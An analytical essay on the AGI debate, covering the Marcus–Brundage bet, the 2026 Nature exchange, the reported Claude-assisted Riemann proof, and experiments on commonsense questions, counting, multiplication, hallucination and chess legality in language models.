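In December 2024 Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, agreed to bet with Marcus. Brundage staked $20,000 against Marcus's $2,000 that AI would manage eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. They kept the film, novel, code and proof tasks but dropped the kitchen task, because neither man wanted the result to depend on robots. They added learning a new video game within hours, writing obituaries and legal briefs without inventing anything, and three tasks to be done "with little or no human involvement": writing a book of Pulitzer caliber, writing an Oscar-caliber screenplay and making a Nobel-caliber scientific discovery.

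### The 2026 exchange in *Nature*

By February 2026 the models were far stronger, and four researchers made the argument from breadth again. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argued that it does. According to Johnson's account for the University of California, they required depth as well as breadth, meaning strong performance within each domain. That answers one complaint about the *Noema* essay, since a program that did everything badly would not qualify. The researchers did not require perfection, mastery of every task, a humanlike mechanism or superiority to people.

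Chen and his colleagues arranged the evidence in three tiers. The lowest is roughly the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges text with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In a San Diego study from 2025, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they chose the real people. The middle tier includes gold-medal results at olympiads and PhD-level problems in several fields. The top tier is revolutionary scientific discovery, which very few people achieve. Chen and his colleagues held that current models had reached the lower two tiers, and that this was more evidence than we require to credit other people with general intelligence. We judge people by what they say and do, without looking inside their heads.

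The philosopher Tim Maudlin attacked that last step in the comments on Daily Nous. He argued that a look-up table with a stored reply for every possible input could pass any typed test, yet nobody would call it intelligent. So behavior alone cannot be the criterion, and it is reasonable to ask how a machine produces its answers. We trust the inference from behavior to intelligence in other people because we know they are built like us. Maudlin is right about the definition of intelligence, but his argument is weaker as an objection to using behavior as evidence, because nobody can fill a table with answers that nobody knows yet.

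Another commenter, Daniel Story, noticed that the essay starts with the standard of a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, but later dismisses requiring tasks that need a body as "anthropocentric bias". Chen and his colleagues used the example of Stephen Hawking, which shows that someone who can hardly move may be brilliant, but not that a system can pass a test defined by what humans can do without doing a whole class of human tasks.

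In their reply, Quattrociocchi and colleagues went back to a 2007 definition by Legg and Marcus Hutter, which measures an agent's intelligence by how well it can reach its goals in many different environments. Quattrociocchi and colleagues argued that language models fell short of that standard because the models had no lasting goals, struggled with long chains of reasoning and relied on people to set up, check and correct their work. In a tweet summarized in New Savanna's *AGI has NOT been achieved* (2026), Valerio Capraro, one of the three, put the complaint about benchmarks more bluntly, saying that doing well on them is different from handling novelty.

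Their best evidence comes from an experiment on judging the reliability of news sources. Models and people often reached the same verdicts, but when the evidence was mixed or thin, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while the models still gave firm answers. A benchmark that scored only the verdicts would not have shown this difference. The difference matters for generality because it suggests where a model that agrees with people on ordinary cases will disagree with them on unusual ones.

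Their economic evidence is less convincing. They cited a forecast that AI would raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, and a report that few firms were seeing meaningful returns. Cost, caution and slow adoption could keep those numbers low even if the models were generally intelligent.

Models had also begun to solve problems left open by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Quattrociocchi and his colleagues replied that these solutions mostly recombined existing techniques, and that some of the problems had stayed open because few people had worked on them.

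### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The next problem, the Riemann hypothesis, was famous. Proposed in 1859, it implies that the prime numbers stay close to their expected distribution, and mathematicians had proved hundreds of results that assumed it was true. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved it with the company's model Claude. He released the proof as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) describes how the organizations behind Lean confirmed the proof by the next day, while other mathematicians ran it independently and with several different checking programs.

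This refutes Marcus's March 2023 objection in at least one case, because nobody had a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and so Claude cannot have found one in its training data. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, made fun of the old idea that language models only recombine text they have seen.

Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" two days later. But he denied that it meant AGI had arrived, because then Alpöge would not have had to guide the work. Alpöge had spent months on it, using his expertise to judge which ideas to pursue. As far as Marcus could tell, current AI could not have done it alone.

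Alpöge's own statement supports part of this. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that he had the two of them working on combining two different ideas from a simpler setting, and that he guided them to the right analogous situation. After that, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". He credits Claude with dozens of steps that astonished him, and gives one that he expected to make fellow mathematicians fall out of their chairs. An earlier attempt also suggests that guidance mattered. Anthropic reported in August that Claude, when asked to attempt the hypothesis, could not resolve it but found a new related result. The two attempts were months apart and may have differed in other ways, so they can't show how much Alpöge's help contributed.

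Even if Alpöge's help was essential, it is a poor reason to deny that Claude has general intelligence. Mathematicians often work together, and a doctoral student who needs a supervisor to suggest a promising approach is still intelligent. Needing a guide shows that Claude could not replace Alpöge, one of the strongest people in the field, but Marcus's 2022 definition required less than that.

Marcus had a better argument about how far the achievement would carry over to other work. Alpöge and Claude relied on Lean and on mathlib, a library in which volunteers had written out more than two million lines of mathematics for computers to check. Medicine and business have nothing like it. A program can also verify a mathematical proof with certainty, which isn't possible for work in most other fields. So he compared the proof to Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Garry Kasparov, which amazed people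 but did not generalize to much else.

The comparison with Deep Blue goes too far, because Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude is a language model that people also use for writing and programming. But the point about checking is sound, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about dangerous AI, agrees with it. In a comment that Mowshowitz reprints, he wrote that the methods should carry over to "anything you can definitely test". He and Marcus disagree about how much that covers, and Yudkowsky thinks it includes making better AI.

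The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, would not count the result as a proof in the full sense. They argue that a proof should be intelligible and give people insight, and nobody can read 17 million lines for insight. This raises a serious question about what mathematics is for, but it has little bearing on whether Claude can solve hard problems, since the checkers confirmed that the argument is correct.

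### Whether the standards stayed fixed

The table applies the wording of each standard to three results: the wide range of tasks GPT-4 could attempt in 2023, an occasional illegal chess move, and the Riemann proof.

| Standard | What it requires | GPT-4's range | An illegal chess move | The Riemann proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bubeck and colleagues, 2023 | Broad reasoning ability, in an early and incomplete form | Enough | A flaw to be expected | Further support |
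| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, 2023 | Competence at a wide range of tasks, including new ones | Enough | A flaw, but compatible with AGI | Further support |
| Marcus, definition of 2022 | Human flexibility, resourcefulness and reliability | Not enough | Counts against AGI if it happens often | Shows resourcefulness in one field |
| Marcus, bet of 2022 | Three of five set tasks in 2029 | Not one of the tasks | Not one of the tasks | Bears on one task, converting proofs |
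| Legg, 2023, as quoted by Marcus | Better than typical people at virtually all cognitive tasks | Not enough without the skill | One task where a typical player does better | Adds little, since typical people can't do it |
| Marcus and Brundage, 2024 | Eight of ten set tasks by the end of 2027 | Not one of the tasks | Not one of the tasks | Bears on proofs; too much human help to count as a discovery |
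| Chen and colleagues, 2026 | Breadth and depth like an individual person's | Breadth, but depth in doubt | People make mistakes too | More than they require |

No single result separates the believers in the table from the skeptics. Systems based on language models have produced both the Riemann proof, which is beyond almost every human being, and illegal chess moves, which a child can learn to avoid. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that we should expect this. They reject the idea that AI is climbing a single scale toward the human level, and propose that it will combine superhuman ability in some domains with subhuman ability in others. If they are right, a threshold for AGI has to specify how much strength in one domain can make up for weakness in another, and most of these standards don't.

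Marcus has hardly changed his verbal definition of general intelligence. He quoted the 2022 version again in 2023, and the reply in *Nature* also emphasized flexibility, generality and reliability. He has changed his tests more. In June 2024 he added a note to the Musk bet that a single system had to pass all three tasks. That requirement is a natural reading of "general", but it was not in the original offer.

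The bet with Brundage dropped the cooking task and limited the proofs to ones that build on mathematics already in formal libraries or close to it, which made it easier than the 2022 bet in those respects. But it was much harder in another, because a system can miss only two of the ten tasks and so has to manage at least one of the prizewinning book, the prizewinning screenplay and the Nobel-caliber discovery. Under the 2022 terms, a system could have won with the tasks involving a film, a novel and a meal, all of which ordinary people can do. Brundage still agreed to the harder list. The two men described success as strong evidence of generality, but they did not say that a system that failed must lack it.

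Marcus was consistent with his 2022 bet when he denied in November 2026 that the Riemann proof meant AGI. The proof bears on only one of the bet's five tasks and doesn't complete it, because the task requires formalizing arbitrary proofs from the literature, and Alpöge and Claude formalized their own argument. But the reason Marcus gave was that a real AGI would not have needed a human guide. The 2022 definition doesn't include that condition, and the bet's coding task explicitly allowed a user to help. Three tasks in the 2024 bet already included the condition, so he did not invent it after the proof.

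Marcus had also made a separate bet about a stronger claim. In 2024 Musk seemed to predict that AI would match every human at every kind of intellectual work by the end of 2025. Marcus (2024), in *Superhuman AGI is not nigh*, pointed out that a single counterexample would refute this. That is correct, but applying the same rule to AGI in the 2022 sense would require far more than Marcus did then.

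The optimists never shared one standard, so as a group they had none to keep fixed. Legg did change his own standard. In 2022 he accepted a definition that included reliability, and in 2023 he offered one without it. Even by this easier definition, the argument in the *Noema* essay did not satisfy him. Bubeck and his colleagues committed themselves to very little by using the words "early" and "incomplete".

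The case for AGI in *Nature* relied on much better performance than the case in *Noema*. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had asked for competence, while Chen and his colleagues could cite olympiad medals. If AGI requires those medals, it had not arrived in 2023 and the *Noema* essay was premature. If it doesn't, it is unclear how much worse a model could be and still qualify. Chen and his colleagues declined to set a cutoff, writing in a passage Daily Nous quotes that "any exact threshold is inevitably arbitrary". Agüera y Arcas and Norvig did not set one either, or say how often a model could fail at simple tasks before they would stop calling it general.

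## Asking later models the questions that earlier ones failed

In the spring of 2023, soon after GPT-4 came out, a reader of Alexander's blog gave the model the 15 questions in *My Bet* and judged that it got every one right. Marcus had used nine of them against GPT-2 in January 2020, and he and Davis had used the other six against GPT-3 that August. They had counted all 15 answers from those older models as failures.

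The tester told GPT-4 to complete the prompts in 50 words or less, mainly because it was slow, and then asked the questions. The tester noticed only afterwards that Alexander had not quoted all of Marcus's questions. The tester also marked the answers, but posted them so that others could check the marking.

One question describes a dinner party in the living room and a dining table wider than the doorway, and the model has to continue the text after "you will have to". In 2020 GPT-3 proposed removing the door, cutting it in half with a table saw and taking away the top half. By mid-2022 a newer version of GPT-3 suggested taking the legs off the table, one of the two solutions Marcus and Davis had called natural. GPT-4 also passed this question.

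Another question is about a lawyer whose suit is stained and who owns a clean, stylish bathing suit. In GPT-3's 2020 answer, the lawyer wore the bathing suit to court. The 2022 version's answer was that this was not normal court attire but that the lawyer could persuade the court to allow it, and Alexander gave it half credit. Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, got almost the same answer, with an added remark that the court might relax its rules in hot weather, and marked it as a failure. GPT-4's tester judged its answer correct, but the score on a question like this depends partly on who marks it.

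In 2022, Davis and Marcus reran 80 of their questions on GPT-3. It answered 50% correctly, compared with 45% in 2020, a difference small enough to be chance. It also got some questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly. One asked how many frogs are on a log if there are six at first, two leave and three join. GPT-3 answered seven in 2020 and five in 2022.

The GPT-4 test, like Alexander's, used only questions that an earlier model had failed, so it could not have caught a change like that. Choosing questions this way can also make a later model look better when it isn't. Language models pick their words partly at random, so some failures will turn into successes on a second try. But luck does not explain GPT-4's perfect score, because a model with an even chance on each question would get all 15 right only about once in 33,000 attempts. Either GPT-4 was better at such questions,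 or it had been trained on these ones.

### Whether GPT-4 had already seen the answers

Marcus had raised the second possibility in June 2022, when he passed on a suggestion that OpenAI might have added his examples to its secret training data. After GPT-4 succeeded, readers distinguished two ways this could have happened. OpenAI might have picked up Marcus's articles by accident while collecting text from across the web. Or people at OpenAI, knowing which questions GPT-3 had failed, might have deliberately trained GPT-4 on the correct answers.

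One reply to the first suggestion was that the web mostly contained the wrong answers. The articles quoted GPT-3's mistakes, so a model that copied them would have repeated that the person who drank the juice was dead. If GPT-4 had instead learned to give a better answer from an article that mocked a bad one, it was doing more than the "massive act of cutting and pasting" that Marcus and Davis had described in 2020.

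This reply is only partly right about what was on the web. In their 2020 article, Marcus and Davis explained how to get the table through the doorway. They also gave the intended ending, "He will make you take it back", to a question from a 1972 doctoral thesis about buying Jack a toy top when he already has one. Alexander's post included correct answers to most of the 15 questions, but GPT-4 could have learned from it only if its training data ran as late as June 2022.

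Rewording the questions is a better check because it tests both suggestions. In 2022, Alexander had tried a similar example alongside each of his questions and found no sign that OpenAI had cheated. A reader did the same with GPT-4 for a couple of the questions, and the model did just as well on the reworded versions, though two questions are very few. Others doubted that OpenAI cared enough about Marcus's criticism to train against it. That seems plausible, but nobody outside the company could check.

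A proper test would need many new questions, written after the model's training had ended. For each published question, the tester would write some versions that change only the names and objects, and others that change the right answer. Davis and Marcus's set already includes variants of one question in which bleach, suntan lotion or lubricant replaces the grape juice mixed into a glass of cranberry juice. In 2022 GPT-3 wrote that the drinker spat out the bleach, but that suntan lotion had no effect on the taste. A model that had only memorized that the mixture is harmless would answer the grape juice question correctly but get the bleach question wrong.

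The tester would then compare the model's scores on the published and new questions. A large drop on the new ones would suggest that the model had learned the answers, and similar scores would suggest that it had learned the skill. Giving both sets to an older model, trained before the originals appeared, would help check whether the new questions were simply harder.

Programs can write new questions of a given kind in bulk. *Semantic Content Determines Algorithmic Performance* (Ríos-García, Alampara and Jablonka, 2026) describes GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that generates school mathematics problems from templates. Models' results varied substantially between versions of the same problem. For tasks such as counting letters, *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) uses random strings, which a model is very unlikely to have seen with their answers. These methods can show that a model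 has learned to handle one kind of question, but not how it will do on other kinds that Marcus may come up with later.

### The charge of moving the goalposts

Alexander complained of a cycle in which a new model impresses people, and then a critic, usually Marcus, finds trivial tasks that it fails and says they require true intelligence. A bigger model then does those tasks, and the critics move on to slightly less trivial ones. Marcus replied that his goalposts "have remained the same" and were all in *Rebooting AI*, which went to press before he had heard of GPT-2. In October 2023 Marcus and Davis made the same accusation against the other side, calling the *Noema* essay "an epic act of goal-post shifting".

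One reader of the GPT-4 results defended the critics without relying on Marcus having been consistent. The rules for a prize should stay fixed, the reader argued, but calling a model generally intelligent means claiming that it is as flexible as a person, and nobody has an exact description of that flexibility or an agreed test for it. People can therefore only keep looking for important human abilities that the model lacks. As long as they find some, "not yet" is the right answer to whether the model is generally intelligent, even if the gaps follow no pattern.

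This is a good defense of the claim that AGI has not arrived, and Alexander accepted something close to it. He imagined a critic pointing out that if you typed "hello" an hour into a conversation with the chatbot Eliza, it greeted you as if you had just met. Its makers could fix that fault, and the critic could still fairly say that the improved version was nothing like a person.

However, the defense needs some limit on what counts as an important gap, or only a perfect model could pass. It would help to record how long a critic had to search for a gap and whether ordinary users would ever run into it.

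The defense also doesn't support Marcus's further claim that language models will keep failing at the same kinds of problem, because that claim requires the gaps to last. Another reader pointed out that if some class of problems will stay hard, somebody should be able to build a benchmark on which models do badly year after year. The person who had put the 15 questions to GPT-4 wanted Marcus to write new ones that GPT-4 would fail, most of which GPT-5 would fail too.

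In October 2023, Marcus and Davis wrote that current models could not follow the rules of chess, count, multiply five-digit numbers, reliably generalize kinship relations or obey an instruction not to make things up. They set no pass mark, but the list is specific enough to check against later models.

### Which model to test

Anyone who puts old questions to later models has to choose a model, and that choice can decide the result. In February 2025 Marcus, in *ChatGPT in Shambles*, asked the latest free version of ChatGPT for a table of American states with their populations and incomes. It left out more than half of the states. After he complained, it produced a longer list that left out Alaska. He then asked it to count the vowels in the names of the Canadian provinces, and it gave British Columbia nine instead of six and counted the h in "Northwest" as a vowel. He wondered how AGI could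 be imminent if AI could not make simple tables.

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, complained that Marcus had tested the wrong model. The free service used GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released the previous May. Todd, who paid $20 a month for the reasoning model o1, asked it for the same table and got all 50 states. He ran out of patience before the Canadian question and instead asked for the vowels in the American states' names, which also seemed to work. He expected the data to still contain some mistakes, as most human assistants' work would, but none of the ones Marcus had found.

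Todd's objection is decisive against Marcus's inference about AGI. To judge how close AI is to some level, you have to test the best systems, and a better one was on sale for $20. But Marcus had disclosed that he was using the free version, and his results are still fair evidence about the reliability of the product most people had. Todd's evidence is also weak, because he reported one conversation with o1 and changed one of the questions.

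This kind of confusion was also common in 2023. Some people made claims about GPT-4 after trying GPT-3.5, and others found that ChatGPT now passed an example it had failed the week before. ChatGPT is a service that runs different models for different users and changes them over time, so a report that it failed is hard to interpret without the model's name and the date.

### The 2023 list at the end of 2026

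Research on counting has the same problem. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) concludes that language models are unreliable at counting letters, because several scored close to the 33% that guessing would give. But its evidence comes from small, older models such as Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2. Larni and colleagues asked newer models, still much smaller than the leading commercial systems, to count the characters in a word or random string. With four worked examples in the prompt, three sizes of Qwen3.5 got 70%, 88% and 96% right, and the largest did best.

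Many of the remaining errors come from how text is split into tokens. Without worked examples or reasoning, the models were correct about 98% of the time on English words that formed a single token, but only 46% of the time on words split into six or more. They did better on random strings, which break into shorter tokens that hide fewer letters, than on English words. If they had relied on memorized answers, they would have done better on the English words. Larni and colleagues also set a harder task, asking for the text between two numbered positions in a document of a few hundred words, and the best model succeeded less than 7% of the time.

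Counting whole items in a list should be easier, because a model doesn't have to look inside a token. Ríos-García and colleagues asked four models from 2025 to count lists of cities, chemicals, names, addresses, phone numbers or emojis. The items were clearly marked off from each other, with no duplicates. OpenAI's o3 was 41 percentage points more accurate on its best kind of item than on its worst, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 had a gap of 24 points. A procedure for counting should work equally well whatever the items are, so this is good evidence for Marcus's view that the models only approximate such a procedure.

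The differences persisted in a more realistic task in which the models could run Python programs. A model with access to Python may still not use it well. *Seeing vs. Counting* (2026) set much harder problems, such as counting the paths in a diagram, and its main model got 63% right by itself and 93% when it wrote a program to do the counting. So models count far better than they did in 2023, especially with code, but they are not yet reliable on every kind of list or text.

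Results on five-digit multiplication have changed the most. In *LLM Mental Math*, an informal check by a programmer who posts as sanand0 (2025), dozens of models tried seven multiplications, five times each. In May 2025, none seemed able to multiply two nine-digit numbers. In June 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got everything right, including the nine-digit problem.

The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because the first answer key was wrong. The programming language JavaScript had rounded the nine-digit answer, so a model that gave the exact product in 2025 would have been marked wrong. The seven multiplications are also public and never change, so models may have seen the answers in training. A tester could easily avoid this problem by drawing new numbers at random, since there are about eight billion pairs of five-digit numbers. Also, 35 correct answers to seven different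 questions can't establish the near-perfect reliability that Marcus expects of a calculator.

These models could write out their working. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that when models have to answer immediately, most get more than 90% of three-digit multiplications right, but even the leading models still fail at five-digit ones. The University of Chicago's *Why can't powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?* suggests a reason. A model has to store earlier results while it produces later digits, and small models trained in the standard way never learned to do this and got less than 1% of four-digit multiplications right. Written working gives a model somewhere to store those results.

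In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) found similar weaknesses in small models that had room to write only the answer. One version of Qwen3.5 got just over a quarter of its three-digit multiplications right, though its wrong answers were off by only about 1% on average. Bolton and colleagues note that commercial systems often use a tool for large calculations, which guarantees correct arithmetic if the model passes on the right numbers. Marcus and Davis's statement is therefore out of date for the best models when they can write out their steps or use a calculator, but it still holds for immediate answers.

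Kinship is the hardest item to check, because Marcus and Davis gave no example of the failure they had in mind. A fair test would use an invented family, so that no model could already know its members, with each relationship stated in one direction only. Given that Ada is Bren's mother and Bren is Col's father, the model should be able to name both Ada's grandchild and Col's grandmother. Without results from such a test on current models, there is no good reason to call this item solved or unsolved.

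Models still invent facts, even with tools. In a comment on *Chain of thought hallucination?*, a blog post from August 2025, a reader described asking ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search service, about the nineteenth-century baseball pitcher Bobby Mathews. ChatGPT wrongly answered that Mathews had not played in 1886. Perplexity gave the right statistic for that year but also gave one for 1878, when he had not played in the major leagues. This is only an anecdote, but a question with no true answer is a good way to catch invention, because a model can't pass by happening to find the right page.

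*Just A Rather Very Intelligent Spoken Agent* (2026) provides stronger evidence from tests of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 as assistants with tools. Both models gave a plausible but wrong reference when asked which proposal had added a particular feature to Python. They also gave wrong answers when asked for chains of researchers linked by joint papers. GPT-5.5 generally used its tools well, but it tended to settle on an answer that looked right before checking the exact details. A calculator helps with multiplication as soon as a model uses it, but a search tool prevents an invented reference only if the model also checks what it finds.

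## Chess results under different prompts

Marcus and Davis's 2023 list also included following the rules of chess. People have tested this with many models, prompts and opponents, because a program can check whether each move is legal and a few dozen games give a rough rating. Under the Elo system, a player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about three out of four points. But this only holds when both ratings come from the same pool of players, and the testers used several pools.

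### GPT-3.5 in 2023

The August case study tested GPT-3.5 against Stockfish, a free chess program that no human can beat at full strength. The website Lichess offers weaker versions of it, numbered by level. GPT-3.5 received the full record of the game each turn, and it checkmated level 1 in 22 moves. Against level 2, it was two queens and a rook ahead when it tried to capture its own queen on move 33. Against level 3, material was even when it tried to move a rook through its own pawn on move 20. The author estimated that the three levels played at about 850, 950 and 1050 Elo, and that the model played at about 1000 and played legally for 20 to 30 moves. In ordinary conversation, the same model had failed much sooner.

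These two illegal moves probably weren't bad luck, because the author asked for a new answer each time and that didn't help.

GPT-4 depended less on the prompt. It checkmated the author in 24 moves during an ordinary conversation, though it did not recognize the checkmate. With the game record, it checkmated level 1 in 25 moves, but against level 3 it began writing moves for both sides at move 29. The author showed every GPT-3.5 game played with the special prompt but only a selection of the GPT-4 games, so the GPT-4 results may look better than they were. Claude and Llama 2 could not play legal chess with either prompt.

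Another hobbyist used nearly the same prompt and had GPT-3.5 play people on Chess.com in 30-minute games. Whenever the model produced an illegal move, the hobbyist resigned for it. The model won 11 games, lost 6 and drew 2, which gave it a rating of 1402. One game lasted 61 moves, all of them legal.

The test was fairly strict because it counted illegal moves as losses, but the hobbyist was lenient in other ways. When the model once replied with ten moves instead of one, the hobbyist started a new chat and asked again. The rating is also uncertain because it is based on only 19 games. A reader objected that the model's rating was higher because it knew more opening theory than its opponents, but knowing openings is part of playing well for people too. The hobbyist tried only two games with GPT-4, and it made numerous illegal moves in them, which conflicts with the case study. Neither tester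 played enough games with GPT-4 to resolve the conflict.

GPT-3.5 looked worse in a much larger experiment. In *Large Language Models on the Chessboard*, Kuo, Hsueh and Tsai (2023) had it play Black in 1,000 games against Stockfish 15.1. They told it to act as a rival player and then sent only White's latest move each turn. If it gave an illegal move, they asked again, and they ended the game after ten illegal answers in a row.

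The model won no games against Stockfish, but this is weak evidence about its ability, since Stockfish also beats world champions. Its illegal moves are more informative. The model tried at least one on about a quarter of its turns. Kuo and colleagues then changed the prompt in eight ways and played 400 games with each version. The table compares the original prompt with six of these versions.

| Change to the prompt | Turns with an illegal attempt | Average length in moves |
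|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 18.8 |
| A request not to make illegal moves | 27% | 18.1 |
| A summary of the rules | 33% | 13.2 |
| All earlier moves, repeated every turn | 31% | 24.0 |
| A list of the illegal moves just tried | 23% | 13.0 |
| Step-by-step reasoning before each move | 37% | 18.5 |
| A description of the board in ordinary English | 47% | 19.3 |

Instructing the model not to make illegal moves had almost no effect, although it recited every rule correctly when asked. Marcus had drawn the same contrast from single games, and these results show it across hundreds.

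The prompt that repeated all the earlier moves was the closest to the one in the case study, and it made games about five moves longer. The share of turns with an illegal attempt also rose, but that comparison is misleading because illegal attempts became more common as games went on. Longer games would have a higher share even if the model played no worse at any given point. Kuo and colleagues also reported better moves with this prompt, but in their figures, White's average lead after 20 moves grew from 2.5 pawns to 2.8.

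So the experiment only modestly supports the idea that the game record brings out better play. But it doesn't refute the case study, because the prompts still differed. Kuo and colleagues put the record after the latest move, in the middle of a conversation, and didn't tell the model that it was a grandmaster.

### Slatton's reversal

Slatton had expected to get GPT-4 to about 1000 Elo but concluded that it could not play chess. On 18 September 2023 he gave the new gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct a PGN header and the moves so far, and had it continue the text. The header, which names the players and the event at the top of a game record, was made to look like one from a grandmaster game. Slatton entered Stockfish's replies by hand. The model beat Stockfish level 4, lost respectably to level 5 and never tried an illegal move. Another user replied to him, recommending that he drop the board descriptions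 and step-by-step reasoning of his earlier tests and stay close to a plain list of moves.

Another user soon repeated the win against level 4. Someone else automated the process and reported in Slatton's thread that the model had played 150 games against Stockfish and 30 against GPT-4, the longest lasting 147 moves, and that 99.7% of its roughly 8,000 moves were legal.

That percentage still leaves about 24 illegal moves. If each came in a different game, 24 of the 180 games, or 13%, would have contained an illegal move. A chess player who broke the rules in one game out of eight would seem very odd to other players, even though almost all of their moves would be legal.

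The ratings from these tests are inconsistent. Slatton put Stockfish's level 4 at 1700 and level 5 at 2000, while the case study put level 3 at 1050. The step from level 3 to level 4 would then add 650 points, which is hard to believe when each of the two steps before it added about 100. The case study also describes its ratings as very approximate. So the 800-point gap between "about 1000" for GPT-3.5 and "about 1800" for the new model does not measure the difference in their playing strength.

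Players also found ways to make the new model look weak. One player, who estimated their own rating in the 1900s, lost more games than they won when playing normally. When they chose a solid but unconventional opening and kept the position closed, with pawns blocking most of the lines, the model looked no better than the GPT-3.5 chat models. In another game, White moved the king out to the edge of the board. The model matched each step with its own king until both kings were on the same file, and White checkmated it on move nine.

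The second game resembles Carlini's joke opening, and the model may again have correctly predicted the next moves of a silly game. The closed game is harder to explain this way because its opening was sound.

Carlini tested whether the model's play depends on the moves that led to a position. He gave the model several thousand tactical puzzles from Lichess, each with the full record of the game it came from. The model solved one puzzle rated 2600 but missed some trivial ones. Then he used a program to find other legal sequences of moves, often absurd, that led to the same positions. The model did only half as well with those histories.

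Carlini suggested two explanations. The strange moves may have resembled play between weak players, leading the model to predict a weak reply, in which case the test understates how well it can play. Or the strange moves may have made the model's record of the board inaccurate, which would support Marcus's view that such models have no dependable record of where the pieces are. Carlini's experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, since either could produce a bad move.

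### Acher's 878 games

Marcus wrote on Twitter that he found the reports of legal play hard to believe, and he asked about the methods and the number of games. Acher, whom Marcus later asked to test o3, answered better than the first enthusiasts had. For *Debunking the Chessboard* (Acher, 2023), Acher spent up to $100 on 878 games with four OpenAI models. The models played against Stockfish at various strengths and against a program that chose legal moves at random. The table counts the games in which a model produced something other than a legal move.

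| Model | Type | Against Stockfish | Against random moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Completion | 70 of 439 (16%) | 16 of 61 (26%) |
| GPT-4 | Chat | 30 of 94 (32%) | 26 of 85 (31%) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | Chat | 28 of 30 (93%) | 17 of 23 (74%) |
| text-davinci-003 | Completion | 51 of 52 (98%) | 21 of 21 (100%) |

The 16% for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct is close to what the 180-game test implies, and only 0.3% of its moves against Stockfish were illegal. But in 53 of the 70 failures, the model wrote "1-0", or the start of it, instead of a move. In a game record, "1-0" means that White has won. The model did this almost always when playing Black, and usually in a hopeless position. Acher checked 48 of these endings and found only four in which the outcome was still unclear.

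This could be read as resigning, or as completing a game record instead of playing. Acher leaned toward the second view but admitted that the model evaluated the positions very accurately. Other failures were stray comments, or pawn promotions that didn't specify the new piece. Even if none of these are counted as illegal moves, 1.4% of the games still contained one. Some of the illegal moves had one piece jumping over another, the kind of error Marcus complains about.

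Almost all of GPT-4's illegal moves actually broke the rules of chess. Acher had a program fill in its incomplete pawn promotions, which he did not do for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, but GPT-4 still scored only 4.5 points in 94 games. He estimated GPT-4's rating at about 1300 and the instruct model's at about 1750. These estimates are better evidence of a gap between the two models than the earlier ratings, because one person measured both in similar ways.

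Acher's usual header named Magnus Carlsen and another world-class player, but the model played just as well when the header had invented names and lower ratings. Its rating fell by more than 200 points when he raised the temperature, a setting that makes a model choose less likely words more often.

Marcus had drawn attention to an experiment in which the model seemed to fail after a random opening. Acher and the experimenter discussed the result and could not reproduce it. When Acher began 73 games with ten random moves, the model broke the rules in only two. Almost none of those positions can have been in the training data, so this is strong evidence that the model did not merely copy games it had seen. It doesn't show that the model played those positions well, because the random moves usually left one side far ahead.

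Acher's results don't establish his conclusion that chat training made GPT worse at chess, because the models differed in their prompts as well as their training. The completion models continued a game record, while the chat models received each move as a separate message. One of the completion models, text-davinci-003, was also the worst of the four models, so being a completion model was not enough to play well.

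Acher's result for gpt-3.5-turbo is also very different from the hobbyist's on Chess.com, where GPT-3.5 almost always played legal games. The hobbyist sent the complete record of the game in one message every turn, and Acher did not. This difference in prompts is the more obvious explanation, though OpenAI may have changed the model between the two tests.

### Was there a chess engine inside?

The gap between two models from the same company made people suspicious. In Slatton's thread, someone pointed out that a chess test had appeared in OpenAI's public collection of model tests six months earlier, and suggested that the company had responded to it. A reader of the blogger Dynomight offered to bet that gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct was secretly passing its moves to a chess engine.

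No outsider could inspect the system, but the games make it very unlikely that it used a hidden chess engine. An engine chooses a move from the current position, so it wouldn't play half as well just because silly moves had led there. It also wouldn't copy White's king walk, or add "-O" to its opponent's castling move, as the model did in one of Carlini's games. OpenAI could have made an engine imitate such mistakes, but that would have taken a lot of work.

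Special training is much more plausible. Willison (2024), in *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now*, quoted a December 2023 OpenAI paper. According to the paper, the data for GPT-4's first stage of training included chess games in PGN, but only games by players rated 1800 or higher. The paper described GPT-4, not gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, though OpenAI may well have used similar data for both. One reader guessed that 1% to 4% of the documents in OpenAI's training data were chess games, but nobody outside the company could check.

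If OpenAI did choose the games deliberately, the model's skill is weaker support for the argument from breadth. It would show that a language model can learn chess from a large set of good games, but not that it learns chess as a by-product of training on internet text. The skill would still count against the claim that such a model can't learn the rules from text, because game records are text and don't state the rules.

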